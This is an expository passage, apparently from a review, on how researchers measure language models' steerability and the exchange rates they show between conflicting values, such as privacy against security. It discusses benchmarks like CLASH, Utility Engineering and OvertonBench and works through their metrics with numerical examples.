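Steering a model towards one value can change others that were not in the instruction. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from moving too far or not far enough, which they call miscalibration. They give each attribute its own dimension and compare the requested movement with the actual movement.

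Suppose a tester asks a model to raise its support for privacy by 0.4 and leave its concern for honesty unchanged. Support for privacy rises by only 0.3, and concern for honesty falls by 0.4. Miscalibration is (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4 = 25%. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 80%. Chang and colleagues applied this method to requests to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal or easier to read. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models, had a median side-effect score of 72%. This result is about style, so it is only weak evidence about values, but the same calculation works for both.

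When a model is instructed to put more weight on one value, it is sometimes correct for its treatment of another value to change too. For example, an instruction to put more weight on privacy should make a model accept cameras less often, and so recommend less security. A tester needs evidence about how closely privacy and security are linked before calling the drop in security an error.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used activation steering, which adds a set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. They tried to move three small models along one of the World Values Survey's two main cultural dimensions, which run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The models also moved along the other dimension, 72% to 81% as far as they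 moved along the targeted one.

The two dimensions are also correlated among real countries, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models may reflect this link. But if both dimensions have the same spread, that correlation predicts a spillover of about 47%, so it would explain much of the effect but not all of it.

The method of steering matters too. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that activation steering towards either of two competing ethical frameworks tended to move the scores for both in the same direction, whereas written instructions were more selective.

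### Putting one value before another

Telling a model to value privacy leaves open what it should give up for privacy. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that specify such tradeoffs, using 345 long dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. For each dilemma, GPT-4o drafted 11 descriptions of a character's values and human editors revised them, which gave 3,795 perspectives. Models then judged whether the character would find a given action acceptable, and could answer "ambiguous".

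To compare two values, Lee and colleagues place a model's choices on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0 means always putting safety first and 1 means always putting self-esteem first, then

steerability towards safety = (default − steered) / default

steerability towards self-esteem = (steered − default) / (1 − default)

A model that moves from 0.4 to 0.1 when the character puts safety first has covered 75% of the available distance. Larger models were more steerable overall, and less likely to be much more steerable towards one value than the other.

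Models that favoured a value by default were somewhat harder to steer towards its rival, with a correlation of −0.243. The formula may create part of this link because it divides a model's shift by the maximum possible shift in that direction. A model with a default of 0.8 in favour of self-esteem that moves by 0.1 scores 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% if it moves towards safety, but 0.1/0.2 = 50% if it moves towards self-esteem.

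The results for balanced characters are more informative about averaging out. When a character recognised both values but put one first, GPT-5 answered correctly 95.4% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 95.2%. When the character gave both values equal weight, the correct answer was "ambiguous", and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 24.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet's to 51.0%. The best of the 14 models on these cases, Mistral 123B, reached only 62.9%. Models could follow an unequal weighting, but they often gave a firm verdict when the weights were equal, which is the opposite of a vague compromise.

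Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points when a character changed from favouring one value to endorsing both. They attribute this to difficulty with changing values. But the correct answer after the change was again "ambiguous", so the same tendency to avoid that answer could explain much of the drop.

### Asking for an exact weighting

CLASH covers three weightings: one value first, the other first, or both equal. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues proposed a finer test, which they call a "trade-off steerable" benchmark. The tester scores a model's output on several objectives and chooses a set of functions that combine the scores, such as weighted sums. The tester then steers the model towards each function f in turn and adds up the results:

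total = Σ f(output when steered towards f)

For a fully steerable model, no other instruction would produce a better result on f than the instruction to follow f.

The camera city can show how this works. Suppose five policies have these scores out of 10:

| Policy | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras everywhere | 10 | 0 |
| Main streets | 9 | 4 |
| Station and square | 7 | 7 |
| Station only | 4 | 9 |
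| No cameras | 0 | 10 |

The tester asks for privacy weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, with the rest going to security. This is a dose-response test, like a drug trial that gives patients increasing doses. At 25%, "main streets" is best, with 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75. Three models might choose as follows:

| Privacy weight | Graded model | Flat model | Model with a sudden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
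| 0% | Everywhere | Station and square | Everywhere |
| 25% | Main streets | Station and square | Everywhere |
| 50% | Station and square | Station and square | Everywhere |
| 75% | Station only | Station and square | None |
| 100% | None | Station and square | None |
| Total | 42.5 | 35 | 40 |

The flat model gets 82% of the maximum without following the instruction, because its fixed compromise is fairly good under every weighting. The switching model gets 94%, although it distinguishes only "mostly security" from "mostly privacy". A total therefore needs a baseline, such as the 35 points available from the best fixed answer. After subtracting those points, the flat model scores 0 out of 7.5 and the switching model scores 5. The individual choices are even more informative because they show where each model stops following the weights.

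A sudden switch is correct when the only options are yes and no. A model that follows the weights should refuse cameras once

privacy weight > security gain / (security gain + privacy loss)

In the earlier railway station example, the gain is 8 and the loss is 5, so the model should switch at 62%. Outside the addiction clinic, the gain is 2 and the loss is 9, so it should switch at 18%. A model that switches at 50% in both places is responding to the larger number in the prompt rather than to the stakes.

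The percentages also depend on how the tester scores each value. If privacy scores ran from 0 to 20, doubling every privacy figure in the table, the best policy at a 50% weight would change from "station and square" to "station only". An instruction to give privacy "50%" has no definite meaning until the tester fixes the scales. Until then, the tester can only check that a higher privacy weight never leads to less privacy. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also doesn't fit the view that some values cannot be traded off at all.

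Researchers have run similar tests, but not this exact one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) presents clinical cases in which every decision serves some values at the expense of others, but leaves weighting instructions to future work. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) includes a dose-response experiment on ten pairs of values, including privacy and autonomy. The dose was the strength of a change to the model's internal activity rather than a stated percentage. Larger doses had larger effects, and every pair moved towards the intended value, but some moved much further than others. The experiment used about 20 requests per pair, too few to establish the exact shape of any one curve.

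### Numerical targets and trained weights

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, gave models numerical targets for the level of each value in a response, such as 1 for care and 0.5 for authority. The correct choice is the available response whose human ratings are closest to the target. In their method, few-shot comparative regression, the model is given five rated examples and scores every response on each value. A fixed formula, rather than the model, then picks the response whose scores are closest to the target.

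With two small models, the method chose the right response out of two 55% to 56% of the time across all possible targets, where chance is 50%. With Llama 3.3 70B, on a sample of targets, it was right 68.4% of the time for general qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, but only 58.9% for moral values. Putting the target in the prompt and letting the same model choose gave 57.2% and 54.8%, respectively. Prompted models had particular trouble with low targets because they prefer highly rated responses by default. Using a formula to choose reduced the effect of this preference.

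But a target level is different from a weight. The formula treats a miss of 0.2 on care and a miss of 0.2 on authority as equally bad, so it can't represent someone who would give up a lot of authority for a little more care. Adams and colleagues leave uneven tradeoffs to future work.

Developers can also build a weighting into training. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained a series of small models, each with a different weighting of helpfulness against a second objective. Before training, they measured the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives favour different responses to the same prompt.

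In human-rated data, helpfulness and correctness conflicted in only 2.7% of cases, and training improved both at every weight. A setting that let users choose between them would therefore imply a tradeoff that rarely exists. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of cases, and the models traded one for the other as the weight changed.

The prediction failed in data rated by GPT-4. Conflict rates were only 16% to 19%, yet no weight improved both objectives. The trained models had begun to write long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, average length fell by more than half and the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. At least part of the apparent tradeoff therefore came from how the models generated text. A similar problem could affect a test of how models trade privacy against security if the judge prefers shorter or less repetitive answers.

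In a separate experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, models became gradually more helpful and less harmless as the weight on helpfulness rose. To reach weights between the trained ones, Tsoi and Dönmez blended the two nearest models. On average, the blend came closer to a model trained directly at the new weight than the nearest existing model did, but it was far off when helpfulness had a weight of 90%.

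### What a model can do and what it does

A successful steering test shows that a model can adopt another perspective or weighting when asked, but residents who ask about cameras without stating a weighting still get the model's default answer. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that steering could create echo chambers.

The defence of steering tests is that we learn more from a failure than from a success. If no instruction can get a model to put privacy before security, the model has probably lost that weighting, or at least users can't bring it out. Sorensen and colleagues make the practical point in their roadmap that a model tuned so heavily towards one perspective that it can't adopt another is of little use to people who don't share that perspective.

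*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that ordinary assistant training reduces steerability. The researchers showed models examples from a particular source, such as one person's survey answers, and asked them to predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons between original models and versions tuned to follow instructions, tuning lowered accuracy in 35, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. On tests of general ability, the tuned models used examples about as well as the originals or better, so tuning had not made them worse at learning from prompts in general.

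Tuning changed the model's confidence more than its accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning reduced accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised log loss from 1.50 to 4.10. These losses mean that the original model typically gave the person's real answer about a 22% chance, compared with less than 2% after tuning.

But a model that resists steering may still contain the variation. *Spectrum Tuning* suggests that instruction tuning might give models such strong expectations that a few examples can't override them. Developers may also block some perspectives on purpose, which could explain why certain models in *VALUEFLOW* would hardly argue against benevolence. The training method in *Spectrum Tuning* usually matched or improved on the original models' steerability, but it was applied to those original models, so the result doesn't show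 whether the variation survives in the instruction-tuned ones. A tester could check by giving a tuned model clearer instructions or more examples. If its answers eventually move towards the human target, training had suppressed the variation without erasing it.

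## Forcing a choice between two values

A model's choices can show how it weighs two values even when nobody has told it to favour one of them. Suppose a tester asks whether to install street cameras at many sites, each with a different security gain and privacy loss, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The point where the answer switches shows how much added security the model requires to accept a given loss of privacy. Economists call this an exchange rate. A single opinion question can't reveal it because it doesn't vary the stakes.

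### Reading an exchange rate from choices

The standard tool is a logistic choice model. The tester scores every site from 0 to 10 for security gain and privacy loss, records how often the model says yes, and finds the coefficients that best fit

log-odds of yes = a + b × security gain − c × privacy loss

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of yes answers to no answers. They are 0 at 50% yes, 1 at 73% and −1 at 27%. The constant a is the lean towards "yes" whatever the stakes. The exchange rate c/b is the number of points of security that make up for one lost point of privacy.

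Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Security gain | Privacy loss | Share of yes | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 73% | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 82% | 1.5 |

Two more points of security raise the log-odds by 1, so b is 0.5. Two fewer points of privacy loss raise them by 1.5, so c is 0.75. The exchange rate is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a is 0. The tester can now predict that the model will again answer yes half the time when the gain is 9 and the loss is 6. If it doesn't, a single exchange rate describes its choices poorly.

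The ratio of the coefficients describes how the model weighs the two values, and their size describes how rigidly it follows that weighing. If b and c were ten times as large, the exchange rate would still be 1.5, but the model would say yes to the second site in more than 99.9% of samples. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the same kind of ratio to measure attitudes to financial risk. They show that a higher temperature shrinks both coefficients by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Making a model's answers more random can therefore bring them closer to those of a divided public without changing the model's exchange rate.

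Rigid models are also harder to measure. In the earlier example, a model accepted cameras at a railway station with a gain of 8 and a loss of 5, and refused them outside a clinic with a gain of 2 and a loss of 9. If it gives those answers every time, they show only that its exchange rate is between 0.22 (2/9) and 1.6 (8/5). Buchanan and Foster note that the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. A tester therefore learns most from sites where the model is almost undecided.

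### Three ways to put privacy first

Many studies summarise a model's choices as a ranking, such as "privacy above security", but models that weigh the two values quite differently can share that ranking. The first model below has a fixed exchange rate of 1.5. The second gives privacy strict priority, so security matters only when no privacy is at stake. The third changes its exchange rate with the setting, from 0.5 at the station to 3 at the clinic.

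| Site | Security gain | Privacy loss | Fixed rate | Strict priority | Rate depends on setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 9 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Station | 5 | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Station | 1 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Clinic | 9 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Clinic | 5 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Clinic | 1 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Privacy wins | | | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Privacy wins most of the time in all three columns. The fixed and setting-dependent models have the same score, although their choices differ on two of the six sites.

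These six sites can't establish strict priority either, because any fixed exchange rate above 9/4 = 2.25 would produce the same six refusals. The tester would have to offer a very large security gain for a tiny loss of privacy, and even a refusal of that offer would only show that the exchange rate is above some very high number.

To detect weights that depend on the setting, the tester can fit each setting separately or let c take a different value at the clinic. A single fit to all six sites would be misleading. At a gain of 9 and a loss of 4, the third model always answers yes at the station and always answers no at the clinic. If the formula leaves out the setting, these answers look like a 50–50 split, and the model appears undecided even though it answers consistently within each setting.

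### From questionnaire to conflict

Models' apparent priorities change when a test moves from general statements to concrete conflicts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a method called Conflict-driven Value Probing in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They take 12 conflicting pairs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which places values with opposing aims on opposite sides of a circle. The pairs include power against universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction against security.

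For each pair of values, the researchers wrote three scenarios, one each from public, professional and personal life. GPT-4o turned these into 1,440 questions under several kinds of prompt. In one scenario, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and must choose between achievement and benevolence, which here means caring for people close at hand. The ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also completed a standard questionnaire, rating how closely 40 short portraits of people matched their own guidelines.

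GPT-4o then scored every response to a conflict from 1 to 6 for how much it resembled someone who holds the value. Zhang and colleagues centred the scores so that each model's average across the ten values was zero, then subtracted the questionnaire profile from the conflict profile.

| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflict | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
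| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Achievement and security rose in half the models and fell in the other half. The researchers describe the overall pattern as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. These results are good evidence that a model's questionnaire profile doesn't predict how it will respond to a conflict between values, but weaker evidence about why.

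One reason is that the values are paired with different alternatives. Benevolence is paired only with power and achievement, and tradition only with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Few people would chase a record while a rival has a heart attack, so a high benevolence score in that scenario is weak evidence of how much achievement a model would give up for a smaller kindness. Weak alternatives can't explain everything, since universalism is also paired only with power and achievement, and its score fell. Centring also complicates the comparison. If only the conformity score dropped by 1 point, its centred score would fall by 0.9 and the other nine would each rise by 0.1.

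The questionnaire asks a model to compare a portrait with its training, while the conflict prompt asks what the people in the story should do and why. The conflict prompt is open-ended, despite the method's name, so a model can propose a compromise. Only a separate "pressure" prompt forces a choice, by saying that any delay will cause total failure and forbidding a compromise. Under pressure, the security score rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and the tradition score fell in nine, losing 0.54 of its earlier gain. A model with fixed weights on its values might also favour security more in an emergency, because more security is at stake.

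The AI judge, GPT-4o, is reasonably reliable. On a sample of 150 responses, its scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with those of three data science students, about the same as the students' correlation with each other (0.76). However, the sample came only from the six older models. GPT-4o had also written the questions, so its interpretation of each value affected both the questions and the scores.

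A more basic problem for a study of averaging out is that models that behave differently can have the same profile. Suppose a model scores 6 for benevolence in half the scenarios and 2 in the others because it responds to the details. Its average is 4, the same as that of a model that recommends a mild compromise and scores 4 every time. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the variation between repeated answers. They didn't vary the stakes in measured steps either, so the data can't be used to calculate an exchange rate between the values.

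### A hierarchy that depends on the missing neutral option

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did estimate exchange rates. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order. Their model gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts

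P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a score on the bell curve into a probability. If the choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. Utilities fitted to their choices predicted held-out choices better, and cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

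To compare different goods, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = α ln N + β

If two goods both have an α of 1 but their β values differ by 2.3, one unit of the good with the higher β is worth about ten of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

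The curve implies that going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10, even within one country. Someone who counts every life equally would not have such a curve. A ratio of ten to one may therefore reflect a weak response to numbers as well as a strong response to nationality. If a model's choices barely depend on how many lives are at stake, it takes a large number of lives to outweigh a slight preference for one country.

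Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the hierarchy of countries depends on the forced choice. GPT-4o favoured some of 11 countries over others when it compared them on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When it compared the same countries on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison, so all the countries received the same score.

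This undermines the claim that the model holds a firm ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't settle the question of the exchange rate. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas the original analysis fitted curves to different numbers of lives. The model may also give neutral answers because it learned to do so on sensitive subjects. And if GPT-4o had no preference among the countries, its forced ratings should have been equal once the researchers reversed the order of the countries, but they still showed a hierarchy.

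A better test would combine both designs by letting the model choose between saving one life in Japan, saving five in the United States, or stating no preference. Choosing the one life when "no preference" was available would support the ten-to-one rate, while choosing the five would contradict it. An answer of "no preference" would not reflect the difference in the number of lives, which is a different fault from favouring a country.

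A neutral option generally helps when measuring value tradeoffs, because a forced choice records a slight preference and a strong one as the same "A". But it also lets a model easily avoid the conflict. Asking each question both with and without the neutral option is more informative than using either version alone, because it separates the answer a model gives when it can stay neutral from the one it gives when it has to choose.

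### Coherent about content, sensitive to labels

Buchanan and Foster found a similar mixture of order and artefact in financial choices. They asked 12 models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of risk. Their formula for the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β is the exchange rate between return and risk. All 12 models were averse to risk, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

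For example, suppose portfolio A has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, while portfolio B has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. B's return is 4 points higher, but its risk term is 905 higher. The two are equally good at a β of 4/905, or 0.0044, so Qwen3 leans towards B and Ministral towards A. Both preferences are moderate. With the fitted coefficients, Qwen3 picks B about 59% of the time and Ministral about 35%.

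The researchers checked whether choices like these are stable enough to count as preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. The lowest score on this test was 86%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and four models had perfect scores.

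Features that should not matter had large effects. When options A and B were identical, choices should have split evenly between the labels, but GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others gave the same label almost every time. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the original two also changed the odds between them. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B and by about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model.

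The two studies interpret label bias compatibly. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model with no neutral option answers "always A" when it is indifferent. Treating such answers as 50–50 made their utilities fit better. Buchanan and Foster correct for the bias by swapping the labels and taking half the difference between the two log-odds. If a model's log-odds of choosing A are 3 in one order and 1 in the other, the half-difference of 1 is its preference between the portfolios, and the remaining 2 is its preference for the label. Without the correction, this model would seem far more decided than it is.

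In a test about cameras, adding a third option that no sensible person would pick, such as cameras that don't record, could change the measured exchange rate between privacy and security. Swapping labels doesn't remove this effect, so a rate from a two-option test may not apply to a realistic decision with several options.

To test their method, Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a β of 0.0045, then estimated β from the model's new choices and got 0.00456. The method can therefore recover an exchange rate when a model has one. Their study covers only one-letter answers about portfolios, without written reasoning, so the models' rates may differ when they reason before answering or when the conflict is moral.

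### Models and physicians on the same cases

Unlike these experiments, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* compares models with people facing the same choices, using 50 clinical dilemmas, 12 models and 25 physicians in the United States. Each case offers two medically defensible actions that serve different values. An involuntary psychiatric hold, for example, protects a patient from harm but overrides the patient's wishes. The models answered each case ten times at temperature 1, and the physicians answered once.

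The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same action. The median entropy of their answers was 0.855, equivalent to a 72–28 split. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero, meaning that the model gave the same answer all ten times in the typical case. The models' answers also didn't vary more on the cases that divided physicians, as the correlation between physician disagreement and variation in the models' answers averaged −0.005.

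The instruction to choose doesn't explain this. When the researchers removed it and allowed models to decline, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two actions.

A single physician asked the same question ten times might also give the same answer every time, so the comparison is a weaker criticism of a model judged as one adviser. But the result does show that repeated answers from one of these models can't substitute for a panel of physicians.

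To compare priorities, the researchers noted whether each action promotes, violates or leaves untouched four values from medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They scored these as +1, −1 and 0, took the difference Δ between the two actions, and fitted

log-odds of the first action = Σ w × Δ

with one weight w for each value. In the psychiatric case, the hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice.

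By this measure, the models differed from each other about as much as physicians did. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.100 between two models' profiles and 0.114 between two physicians'. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so the models could be noticeably less varied than physicians or somewhat more varied. Eight of the twelve models fell within the range of distances from the pooled physician profile that covered 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians.

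The researchers calculate these shares by converting each weight w to e^(w/0.262) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, so the ratio of two shares differs from the exchange rate, which is the ratio of their weights. If two values have weights of 1 and 0.5, the exchange rate between them is 2, but the first value gets 6.7 times the share of the second. Halving both weights leaves the exchange rate at 2 but cuts the ratio of shares to 2.6. A divided panel has smaller fitted weights than a model that always gives the same answer, so some of the distance between them may come from the model's consistency rather than its priorities.

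The profiles also depend on who labels the cases. When eight physicians relabelled them, they agreed with each other only 59% of the time. With the new labels, six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and two kept the same order of all four values. The list of models closest to the physicians changed less.

It is unclear whether the models weigh values differently from case to case, as a physician might. They did respond to the facts, since reversing the value-related details of a case changed 23% of answers, compared with 3% when the researchers just asked again. But as with the street cameras, a changed answer doesn't prove that the weights changed, and the formula gives each model one set of weights for all 50 cases.

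Differences between models do little to help a patient who consults only one. If physicians split 72–28 on a case, patients who see different doctors will get both recommendations, but patients who use the same model will nearly always get the same one.

### When coherence is a sign of averaging

Opinion shares show how many people accept a policy, and choices at several levels of stakes show what it would take to change their minds. This can reveal a kind of averaging that a single question misses. Suppose half a city's residents have an exchange rate of 0.5 and the other half 2.5, and a model has the average, 1.5. All of them always follow their own rate. For cameras with a security gain of 6, support would change as follows:

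| Privacy loss | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model with the average rate | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model's exchange rate is exactly midway between the rates of the two halves of the city, and no resident holds it. The model matches the residents at a privacy loss of 1 and is wrong at every other loss. It refuses cameras that half the residents would accept at any privacy loss on the scale, and at a loss of 3 it accepts cameras that the other half would reject.

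This model would do very well on a test of coherence, while a faithful picture of a divided population might fail one. Suppose a city has three equal groups with these rankings:

- cameras, then more patrols, then no change
- more patrols, then no change, then cameras
- no change, then cameras, then more patrols

Two thirds of residents prefer cameras to patrols, two thirds prefer patrols to no change, and two thirds prefer no change to cameras. Each resident's preferences are coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues use cannot reproduce these shares with any set of utilities. If a model chose each option at these rates and a tester sampled one answer per comparison, the three answers would form a cycle one time in three.

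Cycles appear even when the majority's ranking is consistent. If 60% of people prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z and 60% prefer x to z, answers drawn independently for each pair form a cycle 24% of the time. A cycle rate below 1% would mean that a model answers almost unanimously on questions that divide people. The low rates in *Utility Engineering* are weaker evidence because many of its 500 outcomes are not divisive. Hardly anyone would choose a devastating asteroid impact over a new kayak, so even a model that reflects public opinion would rarely produce a cycle that includes both.

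Two other results from the same study point towards a single shared ranking. Larger models expressed more confident preferences, and their utilities were more similar, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. The models may also share some internal structure. *Constitutional Value Potentials* found that, in five small open models, one axis of internal activity partly predicted the outcome of conflicts between values, though less well when both values were protective, such as honesty and privacy. But the clinical profiles and the fourfold range in risk aversion show that models can differ considerably on particular tradeoffs.

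The study's attempt to change a model's values shows how easily a test can reward averaging. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match how simulated citizens, six for each question, split their votes between the options. This target preserves the citizens' disagreement. But the reported score, which rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, measures only how often the model sided with the majority.

A model that advises or acts for one person should still have coherent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can be persuaded to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start. Coherence is a warning sign only when the model is supposed to represent many people, and a tester can't tell from the model's choices alone which case applies. The tester also needs human choices at the same stakes, recorded person by person, to separate each individual's consistency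 from the disagreement between people.

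## What models write when values conflict

Chatbots usually answer a question about street cameras with several paragraphs rather than a "yes" or "no". The answer can recommend cameras and still describe the loss of privacy, or it can mention both safety and privacy and recommend nothing. Before a tester can score such an answer, someone has to decide which positions it represents. Some tests ask people who hold those positions to decide, while others use a second language model.

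### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, which measures Overton coverage, the share of reasonable positions that a single written answer represents. Fifteen of its 60 questions concern political issues such as gun control and health care, and the other 45 concern subjects such as work, religion and family.

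The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States who resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person received three questions at random, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant

1. wrote down their own view in 75 to 300 characters,
2. rated answers from eight language models from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view, and
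3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The votes determine which viewpoints exist. An algorithm groups people who agree and disagree with the same statements, and chooses the number of groups that separates them most clearly. The viewpoints therefore come from the participants and not from a list that researchers or a language model drew up. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Then

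coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

and a model's score is its average coverage over the 60 questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

The project's website for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* illustrates both scores with a question about carbon emissions, on which 60 people fell into groups of 49, 3 and 8:

| Answer | Group it represents | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
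|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini: strict rules are worth the cost | The 49 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick: the government should take a balanced approach | The 3 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| An ideal answer that sets out all three views | Everyone | 1 | 1 |

The call for balance represented three of the 60 people, though it sounds as if it would suit everybody. Most people on both sides of the question did not see their own view in it.

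Adjusted for question difficulty, scores across all questions ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.35–0.41.) A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so a typical answer represents more than one viewpoint but fewer than half of them. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represents it, the score is still only 0.687.

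The weighted scores are more surprising, because seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score for an answer that represented only the largest group on each question. Models that choose the majority's option on a questionnaire can therefore still write answers in which the majority doesn't recognise its view. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. If five people with the same view rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, three of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that such disagreements are more common in large groups.

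Very small groups can make unweighted coverage misleading, so a reader needs the weighted figure too. With about 60 people per question, the algorithm found an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. On a question about Russia as an ally, it found eight groups among 59 people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the groups, for a coverage of 0.5. Claude's four groups had one person each, for a weighted coverage of 0.068, while Llama's had 51 people in total.

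The ranking of models also depends on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage and DeepSeek V3 the lowest, while on the other 45 questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. All the viewpoints come from Americans, so an answer that covers them might miss positions that are common elsewhere. None of the four studies of Overton coverage in Wu and Bodhwani's review measured it separately for countries or subgroups.

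### Replacing the raters with a model

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro what a participant had written and how that person had rated seven of the eight answers, then asked it to predict the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting the average of the person's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the model did only slightly better.

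The paper's main result for this automated version is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, recalculated the scores, and averaged the correlations. Each comparison therefore kept the human ratings for seven of the eight models, which raises the correlation. The rank correlation between all eight predicted scores in the paper's table and the human scores is only about 0.26. Much of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked second to last in the human scores and first in the predicted scores. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

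The predicted scores were still close to the human ones, with an average difference of about 0.05. But the human scores span only 0.14, so small errors can change the models' ranking. The automated version can estimate roughly how much a new model covers, but it is a poor way to choose between two similar models. It also needs participants' ratings of other answers to the same question, so it can't replace people on a new question.

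### Coverage and neutrality

Models whose answers represented more views tended to seem less politically neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found this by checking their coverage results against an earlier study in which people compared pairs of answers and judged their political slant. Across the seven models and 15 political questions that appeared in both studies, the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, but the earlier study ranked it as the second most slanted model.

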